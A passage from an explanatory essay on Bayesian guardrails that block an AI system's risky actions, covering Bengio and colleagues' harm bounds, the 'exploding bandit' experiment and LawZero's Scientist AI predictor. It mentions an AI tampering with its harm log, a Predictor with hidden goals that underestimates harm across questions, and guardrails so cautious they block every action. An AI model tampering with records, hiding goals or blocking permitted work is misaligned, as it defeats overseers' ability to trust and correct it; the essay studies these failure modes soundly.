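Such a cluster may be the first sign that a drug causes an event nobody had connected with it. Many of the harms that regulators look for are familiar illnesses with an unsuspected cause. But the method cannot discover an event that has no term. FAERS codes events with the Preferred Terms of a standard medical dictionary, MedDRA, as *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions* describes. A doctor who saw an unheard-of reaction would have to report it under the nearest existing terms, and different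 doctors might choose different ones. MedDRA does grow, and *Comparative safety of denosumab and romosozumab in osteoporosis* uses version 28.0, but the dictionary's editors add the new terms, not the Dirichlet process.

The base distribution also affects how quickly the model responds to very rare events. If the expected number of reports for the drug is one thousandth, a first report in the same simplified model leaves the chance of a new cluster at 1%, where it started. Even after five reports, 5,000 times the expected number, the chance is only 55%. The exponential distribution makes rates in the thousands extremely unlikely, so five reports remain very improbable even under a new cluster. With a heavier-tailed base distribution, the chance would rise sooner. Common screening rules are also slow with very rare events, and those in the osteoporosis study require at least three reports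 before they flag a pair.

Hu and colleagues learn the base distribution from the reports, and Tan and colleagues also estimate their prior from data of this kind. How much this helps depends on whether a new drug's harms resemble those of earlier drugs. Cerivastatin, a statin its maker withdrew in 2001, caused severe muscle breakdown, which doctors already knew as a rare effect of other statins. Celecoxib, a painkiller meant to be gentler on the stomach than older ones, turned out to raise the risk of heart attacks. The best-known danger of the older painkillers was stomach bleeding, so experience with them would have been a poor guide to the heart attack risk.

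### A bound from a list of theories

The 4.3% for the log is an average over everything the prior allows. For safety decisions, one might prefer an upper limit that holds with a known probability. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives such limits for a guardrail, a check that blocks an AI system's proposed action if the action is too likely to cause harm.

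Bengio and colleagues start with a countable list of theories, which may be infinite but can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each theory forecasts the observations and gives a probability of harm for any proposed action. One theory is true, but nobody knows which. They compare the list to a committee of wise people with different theories. Averaging the members' opinions can go wrong when the member with the true theory is in a minority. Always following the most pessimistic member is safe, but it lets one wild theory block every action. They propose using the opinion of the most pessimistic member whose theory is still plausible as the limit.

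The guardrail ranks theories by posterior probability and counts a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α (alpha) of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. An invented example with five theories shows the effect.

| Theory | Posterior | Share of the total so far | Probability of harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 100% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 37.5% | 2% |
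| C | 15% | 15.8% | 5% |
| D | 4% | 4.0% | 40% |
| E | 1% | 1.0% | 90% |

The average probability of harm is 4.35%. With α = 0.1, the guardrail keeps A, B and C, and the limit is 5%. With α = 0.03, it also keeps D, and the limit rises to 40%. With α = 0.005, it keeps all five, and the limit is 90%.

The theorem gives a threshold for α that depends on δ (delta), the acceptable chance of failure. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays among the plausible ones forever, so the true probability of harm never exceeds the limit. If the true theory has a prior probability of 20% and δ is 5%, any α below 1% is small enough. The theorem does not require independent observations, so it also covers sources that change over time, provided the true theory describes the change.

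The proof uses the fact that when the data come from the true theory, 1 divided by that theory's posterior does not rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare this quantity to a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If such a stock had more than a 5% chance of ever rising 20-fold, an investor who sold at that moment would profit on average. The chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below a twentieth of its prior is therefore at most 5%.

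A simpler result holds for independent observations from a single source. If the theories on the list are all different, the posterior of the true one tends to 100%. So after enough data, the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability gives a harm probability at least as high as the true theory's. The proof does not establish how much data is enough.

A cautious limit also helps when the data cannot yet separate two theories. Suppose one theory predicts whether harm has occurred and another predicts only whether the log records it. The two agree as long as the recording works, so the odds between them do not change. If α is small enough, the guardrail keeps both under consideration. If the first theory also counts tampering with the log as harm, the guardrail could then block the first attempt to tamper.

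### Why a Dirichlet process gets no such bound

The theorem requires the true theory to have a positive prior probability. A Dirichlet process over distributions covers far more possibilities than any short list, but it gives each individual distribution a prior probability of 0 unless its base distribution allows only one value.

The simplest case is the food inspector's unknown infection rate, with all values from 0 to 100% equally likely. The prior probability that the rate is between 19% and 21% is 2%. For a rate between 19.9% and 20.1% it is 0.2%, and for exactly 20% it is 0. Whenever the base distribution gives an event a probability strictly between 0 and 1, the process spreads that event's true probability continuously over the whole range, so any exact value has probability 0. If the true theory is one of these distributions, its prior is 0, so δ times its prior is also 0 and no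 positive α is small enough.

The result for independent observations fails as well. It depends on a theorem Joseph Doob published in 1949, which says that if the truth is drawn at random from the prior, the posterior converges to it with probability 1. The theorem allows exceptions whose total prior probability is 0. On a countable list, a theory with positive probability cannot be an exception. Under a Dirichlet process every candidate has probability 0, so the theorem does not rule out that the actual truth is an exception. Bengio and colleagues call it a "delicate problem" to work out which truths the posterior still converges to in such cases.

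The posterior can still converge in a weaker sense, by gathering in ever smaller neighbourhoods of the truth, even though it gives the truth itself no weight. After 100 dishes, 20 of them infected, the inspector's posterior gives a probability of roughly 80% to rates between 15% and 25%. After 10,000 dishes, 2,000 of them infected, it gives practically all its probability to rates between 18% and 22%. The same happens with a Dirichlet process for any given event, because its forecast approaches the observed frequency as the data grow. An operator who logs harm as an outcome will therefore learn the system's overall harm rate, if the source does not change.

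That guarantee is valuable, but a guardrail has to judge a particular action. Suppose the operator has 10,000 records, each giving an action's exact running time and whether harm occurred, and every action with a running time above 5 caused harm. The prior is a Dirichlet process over these pairs, used as Ferguson first used it, with a base distribution that gives a 10% chance of harm at every running time. The next action will take 6.31 units. Under the urn rule, a new observation either repeats an earlier pair exactly or comes from the base distribution. No earlier pair has a running time of 6.31, so the forecast for harm is 10%, the same as before any data, even though every recorded action with a running time above 5 caused harm.

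A Dirichlet process mixture would do much better, because episodes with similar running times can share a cluster and a harm rate. The component distribution determines which episodes count as similar. For an action unlike any in the log, the mixture's forecast goes back to the base distribution.

### When the truth is not on the list

Leaving out the truth can be harmless. With independent observations, the posterior concentrates on the listed theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, the average rate at which data accumulate evidence for the truth over a false theory. If the inspector lists every infection rate in steps of 0.1 percentage points and the true rate is 20.03%, the posterior settles on 20.0%, and the error does no damage.

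However, closeness here refers to the recorded data, and two theories that predict the data equally well can disagree completely about harm. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the posterior never settles. A coin is fair, but the prior allows only two theories. Under one, it lands heads with some probability p above one half, and under the other, with probability 1 − p. If p is 60%, each head multiplies the odds between the theories by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which puts the odds at about 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of one false theory. As the tosses continue, the favoured theory will keep switching forever. If an action is safe under one theory and deadly under the other, a guardrail with any reasonable α will sometimes estimate confidently that the action is safe and sometimes, just as confidently,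 that it is deadly.

In the same paper's experiment, the "exploding bandit", the list of theories includes the true one by construction. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions, each described by a string of ten zeros and ones. A hidden string of the same length determines which of these features add to the reward. The theories are the 1,024 possible hidden strings, and each, including the true one, starts with a prior of 1/1,024. The rewards also vary randomly. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if a reward exceeds a threshold, which makes the bandit explode. The agent prefers actions with high expected rewards, so its goal conflicts with safety. Each guardrail blocks an action if its estimate of the chance of an explosion is above a cutoff.

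Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail that knew the true string had almost no deaths when the cutoff was strict. With a cutoff of 10% it had many, as expected, since 25 actions with a 10% risk each would kill the agent 93% of the time. A guardrail that used the ordinary average over theories also had no deaths at strict cutoffs, and generally earned less reward than the one that knew the true string. The performance of the guardrail based on the plausible set depended heavily on α. With α close to 0 it blocked almost everything, so there were few deaths and little reward. With α close to 1 it rarely blocked anything, and deaths were frequent. In between, it did about as well as the ordinary average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

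With a prior of 1/1,024, a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005, and at 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. At larger values of α, the limit held much more often in practice than the theorem guaranteed. This record was partly misleading, because a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true harm probability of 50%, and its successes came from less dangerous actions.

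This is good evidence about the downsides of caution, but it doesn't show how well a guardrail works against a harm outside its theories. Suppose the explosion threshold is 5, and two features that are each worth 1 are worth an extra 3 when they occur together. An action with just these two features has an average reward of 5, so it explodes half the time. None of the 1,024 theories allows features to interact, and all of them put the action's average reward at 2 or less. With the experiment's normally distributed rewards, the chance of exceeding 5 under any of them is at most 0.13%, so even a guardrail that kept every theory would allow the action at a cutoff of 1%.

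### A prior over every program

A much longer list of theories is more likely to contain the true one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that keeps a Bayesian posterior over competing theories and favours simpler ones. LawZero, a research organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio, has since developed the idea. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the theories are causal models written as computer programs, and each must have a positive prior. There can be infinitely many without anyone listing them, as with the generated theories that Henderson and colleagues defend. They can still be numbered, so each can have a positive prior, which a Dirichlet process does not allow.

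The paper still has to assume that the truth is among the programs, and it states this as a formal requirement. The supporting argument is the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a program can carry out any calculation that follows definite rules. This implies that programs can express every known scientific model. The paper's assumption is therefore far easier to accept than the assumption that one of 1,024 strings is correct.

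The drawback is that any complicated truth gets a very small prior. If each binary digit halves a program's prior, a truth that needs 100 digits starts at about 10⁻³⁰, and a 95% guarantee from the 2024 theorem then requires an α below 4 × 10⁻³². With α that small, the guardrail would keep almost any theory that the data had not clearly contradicted, including some under which every action is harmful, so it might block every action. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help. They would also like to derive bounds from partial explanations, similar to the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong, which might remove the need for a single theory that is right about everything.

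The 2026 paper gives a different guarantee. It bounds the chance that training a neural network, the Predictor, to approximate the Bayesian posterior will produce a dangerous one with hidden goals. That chance is at most the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, multiplied by how much training can increase that fraction. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that both numbers are small, because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training rewards it for the effects of its answers.

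This argument defines danger as harm estimated by the posterior, whereas the 2024 bound limited harm under the true theory. The paper leaves open whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards, a question "not settled by our theorems". LawZero's announcement likewise notes that the argument does not by itself cover one-off honest mistakes. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio cites as an advantage that such estimates approach the true posterior as computing power grows, without needing unlimited data. This is an advantage if the posterior is sound. But suppose that new types of failure in the operator's log always cause harm, while the base distribution gives them a harm rate of 10%. Even the exact posterior would put the chance of harm in episode 101 at 4.3% instead of 7.4%, so more computing power would not correct the error.
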